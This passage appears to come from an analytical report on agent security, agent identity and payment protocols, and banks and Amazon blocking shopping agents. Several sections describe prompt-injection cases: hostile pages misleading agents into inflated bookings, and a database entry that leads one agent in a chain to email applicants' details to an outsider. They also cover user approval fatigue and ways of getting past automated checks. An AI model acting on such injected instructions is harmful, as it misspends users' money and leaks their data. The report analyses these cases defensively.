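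Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to restricted agents. It requires the restricted agent to finish with no help, while the unrestricted agent effectively has unlimited human supervision, since a careful company would make it ask before every consequential action. They propose two measures based on human approvals. The approval load is the number of actions, across all successfully completed tasks, that break the policy and so need a person's consent. The completion rate at *k* is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each.

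Suppose an agent attempts four errands and completes three, which need zero, one and four approvals, for an approval load of five. Its completion rate is 25% with no approvals, 50% with at most one per errand, and 75% with as many as it needs. Two agents that both reach 75% could need very different numbers of approvals from their users.

On AgentDojo, basic data tracking cut the approval load by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. The researchers' own agent, which takes the policies into account when planning, cut it by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier system of the same type. It can also ask the user to approve a source instead of an action. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, approving the email once replaces ten prompts. This is convenient, but it makes that one decision matter much more. Garby and colleagues' agent can similarly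 treat untrusted data as trusted. Only two attacks succeeded against it in 1,296 runs, and both used a fraudulent payment request in a file the agent had accepted.

### Whether people read what they approve

Most of these designs end with a person who approves the risky step, so the middle position is weak if people approve without looking. The evidence suggests that many do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

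Habituation explains only part of the problem, since five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Showing people fewer prompts would help, but it wouldn't make them reliable.

The experiment may exaggerate the risk for hotel bookings. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and a software command is much harder to judge than "Lakeside Inn, two nights, $340". Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, though many may have wanted a different approach for reasons unrelated to safety. People seem to engage more with a question about what they want than with a request to authorise a technical step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of accidents with agents and files, supports this. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31,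 the approval prompt gave too little useful information, for example by showing a command without indicating what it would do to the files.

People may not notice when their attention lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with interviews with 12 AI users, found that they could describe supervising less closely but often hadn't recognised it at the time. Attackers could exploit such lapses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that wear users down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, so some supervision may change form without disappearing.

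An agent's summary is a particular problem when the agent has also read the hostile page. If the hotel lied about its fees, the user sees "$170, no fees" and reasonably approves the booking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if they can "independently see into the loop". For purchases, that means showing the user the seller and total from the payment system, as ChatGPT Wallet's review step might do, instead of the agent's account of them.

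Guidance from Chrome for Developers has a similar weakness. It tells developers to assume that a website's tool changes something, and to ask for confirmation, unless the tool's description or annotations clearly state otherwise. But the website writes those descriptions, and the guidance warns that they may be hostile.

Anthropic replaced most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. This is much better than the testers did, and the rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it runs longer without interruption, but Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the check. It attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. An automated check is therefore a good reason to ask people fewer questions, but it can't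 replace firm limits on what the agent can reach, because it is probabilistic.

### Whether a restricted agent still makes an agentic Web

The main objection to the middle position is that it achieves safety by giving up on the idea of an agentic web. Yang and colleagues imagined an agent that books a flight without further intervention. An agent that can't open email, visits only approved sites and stops at the payment page is closer to a search engine that fills in forms. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that restricting an agent's scope may make it less usable.

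Many errands don't require much freedom. Booking a hotel involves a search, a comparison and a payment to one business, and a planner can write down these steps before reading any hotel's page. When Kolluri and colleagues tested their agent on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks in which the plan never depends on untrusted content, it needed no approvals. Better planners should allow more errands to work this way. The user still has to approve the hotel, but most people would want to do that anyway.

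Errands are much harder to protect when the user lets a stranger's text decide what happens. "Pay the bills in my inbox" and "do whatever the school's newsletter asks" both tell the agent to follow instructions from untrusted sources. The two attacks that beat Garby and colleagues' agent exploited a task of this kind, and so did one of the two that succeeded in CaMeL's original tests. Tracking where data came from doesn't distinguish an honest request from a fraudulent one in the same file, so a policy can only block both or allow both. The user could list the companies that the agent may pay, but would then have to keep the list up to date, which is part of the agent's job.

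The objection is stronger for agents that deal with other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. A hostile entry in the database didn't change the plan of the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator included text from the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as its user's words. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

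They also proved that this weakness is general. If one agent can read untrusted text and use it to write another agent's instructions, the second agent's plan depends on untrusted text, even if each agent is secure by itself. Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The coordinator would tell the messaging agent, "send the attached summary to the attached recipient", and that agent's planner would never see the attachments. This separation stopped every attack in their tests and reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average, or less than one point for the strongest models.

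Their remedy works when one developer controls all the agents. But a hotel's agent belongs to a stranger, so the user's agent would have to treat everything it sends as untrusted data. The user's agent could still safely receive a price or a list of available dates. If the hotel's agent proposed a new procedure, such as paying a deposit through a different company, the user's agent would have to refuse or ask the user. Agents could therefore exchange facts but not negotiate freely.

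Limited deployment best suits one-off errands in which the agent can make a small payment and visit a few relevant sites, but can't access the user's other accounts. But companies now advertise personal agents meant to run all day across thousands of apps. OpenAI's dots follow Meta's Rule of Two when they work without an assigned task, because they can then read the user's apps but not change anything. Meta admits that some highly sought-after uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as a background process in which asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

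## Identity, permission and payment systems for agents

When someone logs in to a hotel's website, the site gives their browser a session cookie, a short string of text that the browser sends with every later request. The site treats whoever sends the cookie as that customer. An agent working in the same browser sends the same cookie, so the hotel can tell from it whose account is in use but not whether a person or a program is using it. The cookie also doesn't include any limits the user set for the agent, such as a maximum of $200 a night.

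Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, describe online identity as tied to accounts. Services identify who did something from logs of credentials, network addresses and session details. This works well enough when one person signs in for a short session. But an agent may sign in once, carry out thousands of actions while the user is asleep, and pass parts of the work to other agents. Tang and Saadé warn that users and even administrators may not know whether a person, an agent or a mixture of the two took a given action.

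Knowing who placed an order matters most when the order is disputed. Suppose a guest denies making a $900 hotel booking. The hotel's log shows a valid login and a valid card, but it would show the same thing if the guest had made the booking and regretted it, if the agent had misread the request, or if a hostile page had taken control of the agent. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk on payments written for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) says the key question for them is who placed the next order.

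A hotel that receives a booking from an agent would like to know which company runs the agent, whom it acts for, what that person allows it to do, and whether they agreed to the booking. Engineers are building a separate system to answer each question, and some of these systems are much further along than others.

### Proving which agent is calling

Websites already try to recognise honest bots. Many bots give a name in the User-Agent field of each request, but anyone can copy the name. Some operators publish the network addresses their bots use, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to one customer after another. Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures instead. It is a protocol from a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards. An agent's operator signs messages with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes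 a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the working group's September draft, sets out the steps. The operator publishes its keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and states what the signature covers, when it expires and where the keys are published. The hotel's server fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can store the keys for later requests. The address then serves as the agent's name, so the hotel can log, allow, slow down or block the agent.

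A valid signature shows only that someone holding a key from that address signed the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Their protocol leaves out delegation. If ChatGPT sent the hotel a signed request, the signature would give the hotel good reason to believe the request came from OpenAI's systems, but it wouldn't show which user was behind it or what that user wanted.

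The draft also allows a signature to cover only the name of the site. Such a signature is valid for any page, action or content on that site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Someone who captured a signed request to the hotel's search page could therefore reuse its signature in a request to the booking page. Agents can prevent much of this by also signing the page address, the type of request and a fingerprint of the content, but the draft does not require them to.

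A server can also misattribute requests if it stores keys from many operators without recording which address each key came from. An attacker could publish a key at their own address, then use it to sign a request to a hotel's server while giving OpenAI's address as the source. The server would find the key, accept the signature and log the request as OpenAI's. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because the server would never contact it. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the key and the address together.

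Web Bot Auth is in use but isn't yet a standard. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from attacks, already verifies the protocol's signatures, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, which leaves little time to reuse a copied one, but it doesn't check the single-use numbers that could prevent reuse entirely. The working group had planned to send its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, but it was still working on a draft in September.

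Signing is also voluntary, and Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. Sites can use it to admit agents they trust, but a dishonest agent can leave its requests unsigned and pass for a person. Even honest developers may hesitate to sign, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Developers will probably sign consistently only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

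### Giving an agent limited permission

A user could let an agent into a calendar by handing over the password, but the agent could then do anything the user can, including change the password. OAuth 2.0, a standard published in 2012, avoids this. The agent sends the user to the calendar service's own login page, where the service lists what the agent wants to do. If the user agrees, the service gives the agent a token, a string that works only for those actions. The token can expire after an hour, and the service can cancel it without affecting the user's password.

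Millions of people already use OAuth to delegate access when they connect one app to another, so services that offer it have much of what an agent needs. For example, a user can give an agent read-only access to a calendar so that it can find free dates for a trip but can't delete meetings.

OAuth fits agents badly in other ways. A conventional app with permission to read a calendar does the same thing every time. The IETF draft *AAP* (2026), an individual proposal that the IETF hasn't adopted as a standard, points out that an agent with identical permissions can behave differently depending on what it has read. The usual permissions are also too broad. A user who wants the agent to find a loyalty number in last year's hotel confirmation usually has to let it read the whole inbox, because few services offer permission to read a single email.

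The draft also addresses the risk that an agent may reveal its own credentials. If the token is in the model's context, a hostile page can try to get the model to repeat it, so the draft requires developers to keep secrets out of that context. Meta says that Muse follows the same principle and can use stored passwords without seeing them. This reduces the risk of a leak, but an agent that logs in with a password still gets access to the whole account.

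Another IETF draft would keep OAuth and add information to its tokens, including which agent holds the token, what task it is for, what limits apply, and when a person must approve an action. The tokens would also record delegation chains, so if a user's agent passed the hotel errand to a specialist travel agent, the hotel could see that the user had authorised the first agent and the first had authorised the second. Both drafts are early proposals, and a hotel can't rely on agents to present such tokens.

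Tang and Saadé would go further and have services keep reviewing an agent's authorisation. An agent with permission to change bookings might lose it after trying to cancel ten in a minute. A fixed scope would allow all ten, because each cancellation falls within the permission the user gave.

### Reaching tools and other agents

Once an agent has permission, it needs a way to use the service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets a service describe its tools to an agent in a standard form. WebMCP does much the same for tools on a web page. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from April 2025, lets agents built by different companies pass tasks to each other. For example, a user's agent could ask a hotel's agent to arrange a stay and then wait for the result.

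Developers already use MCP widely. A2A is less relevant to ordinary shopping, since most agents that buy things today use a shop's pages or checkout system rather than dealing with another agent. WebMCP is newer than both.

These protocols make it easier to connect an agent, but they don't ensure that the connection is safe. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) describes agents as "probabilistic callers" that may choose the wrong tool, give the right tool the wrong inputs, or retry unexpectedly. For example, if a hotel's booking tool accepts a request but its reply gets lost, an agent that tries again may book two rooms, even though the protocol worked correctly each time. The paper proposes limits on how often an agent can call a tool, compulsory records of what it did, and tests that a service must pass before release.

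WebMCP lets a site mark a tool as read-only, mark its output as untrusted because it contains material such as guest reviews, and restrict the tool to sites it trusts, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*. An honest booking site could use these labels to warn agents that its reviews may contain hostile instructions. But the site writes the labels, so they protect agents only from problems that the site's owner wants to prevent.

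Fenoglio and colleagues tested their system for signed agent packages by injecting 716 violations, such as packages altered after signing. The system blocked all of them and accepted all 295 legitimate cases. But the researchers point out that a valid signature ties a package to a key without showing that the signer deserves trust. The user's software still has to keep its own list of accepted signers, and a malicious instruction can still misuse a tool that the user has approved.

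### Checking out and paying

Several payment systems for agents, with easily confused names, appeared between 2025 and late 2026. Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?* explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records permission but doesn't place orders or move money. Systems such as OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) handle the checkout, and existing payment networks usually move the money.

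| System | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACP (OpenAI and Stripe) | Lets an agent use a store's checkout directly | In use by ChatGPT |
| Universal Commerce Protocol, UCP (Google) | Connects agents to stores for shopping and checkout | In use by Google's agent |
| AP2 (Google) | Records what the user authorised, in signed mandates | Published; version 0.2 is a pre-release |
| Verifiable Intent (Mastercard and Google) | Keeps a tamper-resistant record of the user's authorisation | Published as open source; Mastercard plans to add it to its Agent Pay service |
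| Intelligent Commerce and Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Handles card payments by agents and identifies agents to shops | Visa announced live agent transactions in July 2026 |
| Intent Intelligence (American Express) | Captures and checks the user's instructions before payment | Published in October 2026; no live integrations |
| x402 | Lets software pay for a web request as it makes it | Published; aimed mainly at payments between machines |

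x402 takes its name from code 402 in the Web's own protocol, which means "payment required". A site that charges for data replies to a request with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a payment attached. This suits an agent that needs to pay a fraction of a cent for a weather report. It is less suitable for a hotel booking, for which the guest may later want a refund.

The best evidence on the use of commerce protocols comes from Forter, which sees orders across its merchant network. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that only 20% of agent orders in the week of 23 November went through a commerce protocol. For the other 80%, agents such as Muse and Grok opened the store's pages, filled the cart and typed in the payment details as a person would.

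In the week of 7 September, only 15% of agent orders went through store pages. The share has risen since, probably mainly because of Muse, which Forter first detected in the week of 21 September and which placed 53% of the orders in the week of 23 November. Agent orders grew about sixteenfold over roughly the same period, so the number of protocol orders seems to have nearly quadrupled even though their share fell sharply. An agent that relies on a protocol can buy only from stores that support it. Stores are still adopting protocols, but agents that need no cooperation from the store have grown much faster.

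Signed mandates are even rarer than the 20% figure suggests. ChatGPT, which uses ACP, placed 18% of the orders, and Google's agent, which uses UCP, placed about 2%. UCP handles mandates through an extension that the parties have to enable, according to AP2's documentation. Unless other agents use mandates in ways that Forter doesn't record, at most about one order in fifty came with one. More than 60 firms supported AP2 when Google launched it in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, but supporting a launch requires very little of a firm.

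### The hotel booking with a signed mandate

AP2 is the most complete public design for proving what a user authorised. Suppose the agent has chosen the Lakeside Inn, which charges $340 for two nights, and the user is there to approve the booking. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps that follow.

1. The hotel's system creates a checkout listing the room, dates, terms and total, and signs it. The hotel can't later deny having made this offer.
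2. The agent prepares two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. Each contains a hash of the hotel's signed checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code with no language model, shows the user both mandates. The user approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the surface signs them.
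4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's card details. That company checks the signature and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel, which checks that the fingerprint matches its own latest checkout. The hotel's payment processor separately checks that the token belongs to this booking.
6. The hotel and the processor return signed receipts.

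Two protections don't depend on the agent's judgement. If a hostile page gets the agent to replace the $340 room with a $900 suite after the user has signed, the fingerprints no longer match and the hotel must refuse the order. A thief who steals the payment mandate also can't use it for a different purchase.

The user may instead want the agent to book later without asking again. In that case they sign "open" mandates, which contain limits in place of a finished purchase. For the Chicago trip, the limits might look roughly like this:

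```
May book
  hotels:   Lakeside Inn, Hotel Marlow
  item:     one standard double, 12-14 March
May pay
  amount:   at most $400 in total
  payees:   the same two hotels
For both
  agent:    only the holder of this agent's key
  expires:  in one hour
```

When the agent finds a room that fits, it signs the finished mandates with its own key and presents them along with the open ones. The hotel checks the booking against each limit on what the agent may buy, and the card company does the same for the payment. If the hotel isn't sure the room is what the user meant, it can send the agent back to the user.

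AP2's standard limits cover the merchants, items, total amount, payment date and number of repeat purchases, but not the price per night. For a two-night stay, the user's "$200 a night" has to become "$400 in total", which would allow a single night at $390 unless the mandate also specified the dates of the stay. Developers can define new limits, but every hotel and card company that checks a mandate would then need software that supports them. Listing the acceptable hotels in advance also requires the user to do some of the search they wanted to delegate.

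In a dispute, the hotel can produce the checkout it signed, the user's approval of that checkout or of limits that include it, and a receipt. The card company can produce the matching approval for the payment, but that approval contains only a hash of the booking, so the company has to get the details from the hotel or the agent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't provide an automatic way to do this, and it doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or who wins the dispute.

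### What a mandate cannot prove

A mandate can prove that a user approved a purchase, but not that the agent described the alternatives accurately. Suppose false claims on the Lakeside Inn's page lead the agent to recommend it. The trusted surface correctly shows "two nights, $340", and the user signs. Every signature is valid and the hotel can show that the guest agreed to the booking, even though the false claims led the guest to the wrong hotel.

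AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. When an injection leads the agent to choose a bad product, the only promise is that the purchase stays within the signed limits. This promise is useful for a $400 hotel stay but much weaker for a user who signs a broad limit, because everything inside the limit then counts as authorised.

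An agent can also be deceived before the user signs anything, because it writes the mandate from its own understanding of the request. If a hostile page has misled it into believing the trip requires a $150 "reservation guarantee", it can include that charge in the limits it asks the user to approve. The user is then the last defence. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment failed in that role, though a price on a plain screen should be easier to judge than a software command.

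It may also be unclear whose signature is on the mandate. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after the user consents, so the user never holds a key. It also lets one company run the agent, the trusted surface and the service that holds the card details. The signed record would then depend largely on that company's own account of what its customer approved. Card companies may accept this from Meta or Google, but it is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only the user controls.

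Users also describe what they want in ways that software can't check. American Express has promised that it will eventually protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided that the agent has sent it the customer's confirmed instructions. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), claims may not be available when the instructions are subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". Yet people want to delegate errands like booking a nice hotel near the lake. Describing a purchase more precisely gives stronger evidence of what the user asked for, but it reduces the work the agent saves.

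Some gaps in AP2 are normal for an unfinished protocol. An agent is not supposed to use one open mandate for two purchases, but card companies are allowed, not required, to reject a second attempt. If they don't check, a faulty or compromised agent could book both hotels and spend nearly $800 on a $400 limit. The documentation also defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example, 100.50, looks like dollars. If one company's software wrote cents and another's read dollars, a $400 limit would become $40,000. Engineers can fix problems like these fairly easily, and public drafts help them do it before much money is at stake.

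A larger omission concerns agents that hire other agents. AP2's designers think one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another, but the current version does not cover this. If the user's agent hands a hotel booking to a specialist travel agent, there is no agreed way to show the hotel how the user's permission reached the second agent. An agentic Web in which agents mostly deal with one another would need such a method.

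### The work on common standards

Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry standards group behind passkeys, a replacement for passwords. On 28 April 2026, the alliance announced a new group on how users delegate to agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A separate group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for purchases by agents. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how a user's consent is expressed, and Verifiable Intent covers how others check it as evidence.

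Putting competitors in the same group makes it more likely that a hotel will be able to check a mandate from any agent, but it doesn't mean a standard is ready. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes the work as still at an early stage. The most important addition in version 0.2, purchases made while the user is away, arrived with the same release.

Card companies are also working through EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards and has put out a draft framework for card payments by agents for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the proposal would let companies involved in a payment register and retrieve what the consumer authorised, before, during and after the transaction. A bank would then no longer be left with only a digital fingerprint of a booking and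 not the booking itself. EMVCo may also develop "know your agent" checks to identify the agent behind a payment.

Other bodies are working on the layers beneath payment. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and Anthropic donated MCP to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards and research on agent security and identity. NIST's standards are usually voluntary for companies, so the initiative's influence will depend on whether developers and large buyers adopt them.

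Merchants probably won't get a single protocol for agents. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns that waiting for one to win may be the biggest mistake they can make. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard seem to agree, since they are working to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). If they succeed, a small hotel could support several protocols through its existing payment processor without building anything itself.

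A standard way to prove what a user authorised could plausibly exist well before 2029, because the designs are public and the largest card networks want one. It is less clear that most purchases will use it. Muse can already book a room without a mandate at any hotel whose site doesn't block it. The hotel receives a completed form and a card number, neither of which shows what the guest asked for.

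## Whether banks, websites and the law will let agents act

Whoever runs a website or account can turn an agent away even if its user has authorized it. In autumn 2026, several of the largest American banks and Amazon did so. Refusals by banks and by websites affect different tasks. An agent can book a hotel with a card number on a site that doesn't block it, even if the bank bars agents from its login page. To pay bills or move savings, it usually has to get into the bank account itself.

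### What the banks decided

Meta's launch of Muse in September seems to have prompted the banks' announcements, most of which came in a single week in October (National Law Review, 2026). EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* covers the banks that followed.

| Bank | Date | Effect on outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October; new terms from 1 January 2027 | Bars them from acting in accounts. Under the new terms, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does |
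| Bank of America | 14 October | Limits their access to deposits and wants a person to approve any money that leaves |
| Charles Schwab | 14 October | Blocks agents that log in as clients |
| Citi | 16 October; new terms in November | Bars them from logging in or making transactions. Customers who let one in anyway are responsible for what it does |
| Citizens and Ally | November | Warn customers that they are, or could be, responsible for agents they authorise |
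| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Lets customers use them at their own risk, and can cut off any agent |
| PNC | December | Bars them from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits it |

Schwab blocks the agents it detects, while Wells Fargo's new terms don't keep agents out of accounts but make customers bear the losses. JPMorgan is both blocking agents and changing its terms, so if an agent got past the block, the new terms would still treat whatever it did as authorised by the customer.

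Wells Fargo describes its updated online access agreement in slightly softer terms than most reports do. It tells customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to The National Law Review, the agreement itself goes further. It treats every transaction by an agent as authorised and disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do.

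Nobody knows how many agents are already at work in bank accounts. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said the firm blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week and took the low number as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their accounts. It could also mean that Schwab catches few of them. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would have distinguished their activity from his.

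In late October the news site Axios reported that banks had found agents inside customers' accounts, and that some agents had contacted bank call centres. In many cases the customers had supplied the login themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Morgan Stanley has started blocking agents too, but told Axios it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. The banks therefore seem to have acted mainly because of what they expect agents to do.

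### Security and cheap deposits

Banks and websites have a strong security reason to refuse agents. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks just like the customer and has the same powers, so an attacker who takes control of it can try anything the customer could do. Wurster complained that "we can't control it, the client can't control it", and that nobody knows who would be liable.

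If people get used to sharing passwords with agents, criminals can exploit that habit without attacking any agent. According to The National Law Review, phishing campaigns that use fake agents already target retail and payment systems. Banks have told customers for years never to share their logins, and that advice is much harder to follow if there is an exception for software that seems helpful.

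The commercial argument is about money that customers leave in accounts paying little or no interest. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, and some alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year, and would earn $400 at 4%. Most people don't bother to move the money, but an agent could do it every week. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls the extreme version an "agentic bank run", in which software seeking better rates drains deposits from banks that nobody thinks are in trouble.

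JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. That is a worst case, since it assumes customers would move every dollar or demand the higher rate. Charlie Scharf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, called the fear "completely overdone" because customers have long been able to move their money online in minutes, according to Pan's *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (2026). But agents would remove the small effort that has kept the money where it is, which weakens his argument.

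Banks probably have both motives, but neither fully explains their behaviour so far. Wells Fargo has as much reason as the others to worry about deposits, yet it set terms for agents instead of blocking them. Most of the banks that stop agents from moving money still let them read balances, so an agent can tell its user about a better rate. JPMorgan is building its own tool for sweeping cash, and Schwab has launched an assistant called Charley, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

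Banks' motives will be easier to judge once they can offer agents a safe connection. If security is their only concern, they should then let an agent move small sums to payees the customer has already approved. If they still refuse transfers to a rival's savings account, that would suggest they are protecting their deposits.

### The case for letting customers decide

The investor David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended agents shortly after the Axios report (The Blaze, 2026). He argued that most of the activity was customers sharing their logins so that agents could act for them, which may break a bank's terms but is "in no way" a cyberattack. He wants banks to support agents that users direct, and gave American Express as the model. American Express is an authorised connection in Muse, so customers can grant, limit and withdraw access.

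Sacks and the banks agree more than they appear to. He called read-only access a sensible interim step, and said that full access with a user's credentials is in a different risk category and needs care. He and the banks differ mostly over what should come next, and how soon. JPMorgan has given no timeline for letting agents act directly. Bank of America says it will keep its limits until it has rules for who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and it is working on those rules with agent developers.

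AI companies make the broader claim that people should be able to choose the software they use. In The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, a Perplexity spokesperson described the company's fight with Amazon as one for "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want". That principle is reasonable for browsers, which people can use without a bank's approval. But an agent, unlike a browser, can take instructions from the pages it reads, and the bank may have to refund the customer if something goes wrong.

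Some companies are moving towards the banks' position anyway. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would notify a company when a personal agent is acting for one of its customers. Google and Anthropic have introduced read-only personal finance tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

Banks have already fought over access by budgeting apps, which used to log in with customers' passwords and copy the figures off the screen. Banks disliked this for many of the same reasons. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, issued a rule that would have made banks provide account data to customers and their authorised third parties through a proper interface, free of charge. Bank trade groups sued the same day, a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the compliance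 date for the largest banks passed without effect in April 2026. In August the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. The bureau has yet to settle whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. If agents count, banks would have a much harder time keeping them out of account data.

### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. A federal judge in California found that Amazon had strong evidence, and in March 2026 temporarily barred Perplexity from using its agent on Amazon's site.

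The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, threw out that order on 4 August. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's device and communicates with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help, so Perplexity was unlikely to have broken the law. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

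Amazon had a precedent on its side. In 2016, in Facebook's case against a company called Power Ventures, the same court held that a site can withdraw a company's access by letter, even if users have shared their logins with it, according to Mondaq. In the new ruling, the court left that rule standing but found that Perplexity isn't the one accessing Amazon's site.

This may not help Muse, which runs in Meta's cloud. Meta's machines contact Amazon's, so a court could decide that Meta is accessing the site. The Ninth Circuit limited its holding to the record before it, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the question as one no appeals court had faced before. An agent's legal position could therefore depend on whether it runs on the user's laptop or in a data centre, which most users would neither know nor care about.

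On 10 September the appeals court left its August ruling against Amazon in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). By 1 December the trial judge had narrowed the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Neither side has won the case, and the August ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely to succeed under the anti-hacking laws.

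Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant on the evening of 20 September without waiting for the courts, after Meta had declined to take Amazon out of the product. Bishop (2026) first reported, in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, that shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions of use the shoppers had agreed to. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

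Amazon's reasons, like the banks', are partly about security and partly about business. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta hides passwords from Muse, which is meant to stop the model leaking them but doesn't address Amazon's concern that another company holds them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Perplexity similarly says that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, which probably explains much of Amazon's hostility.

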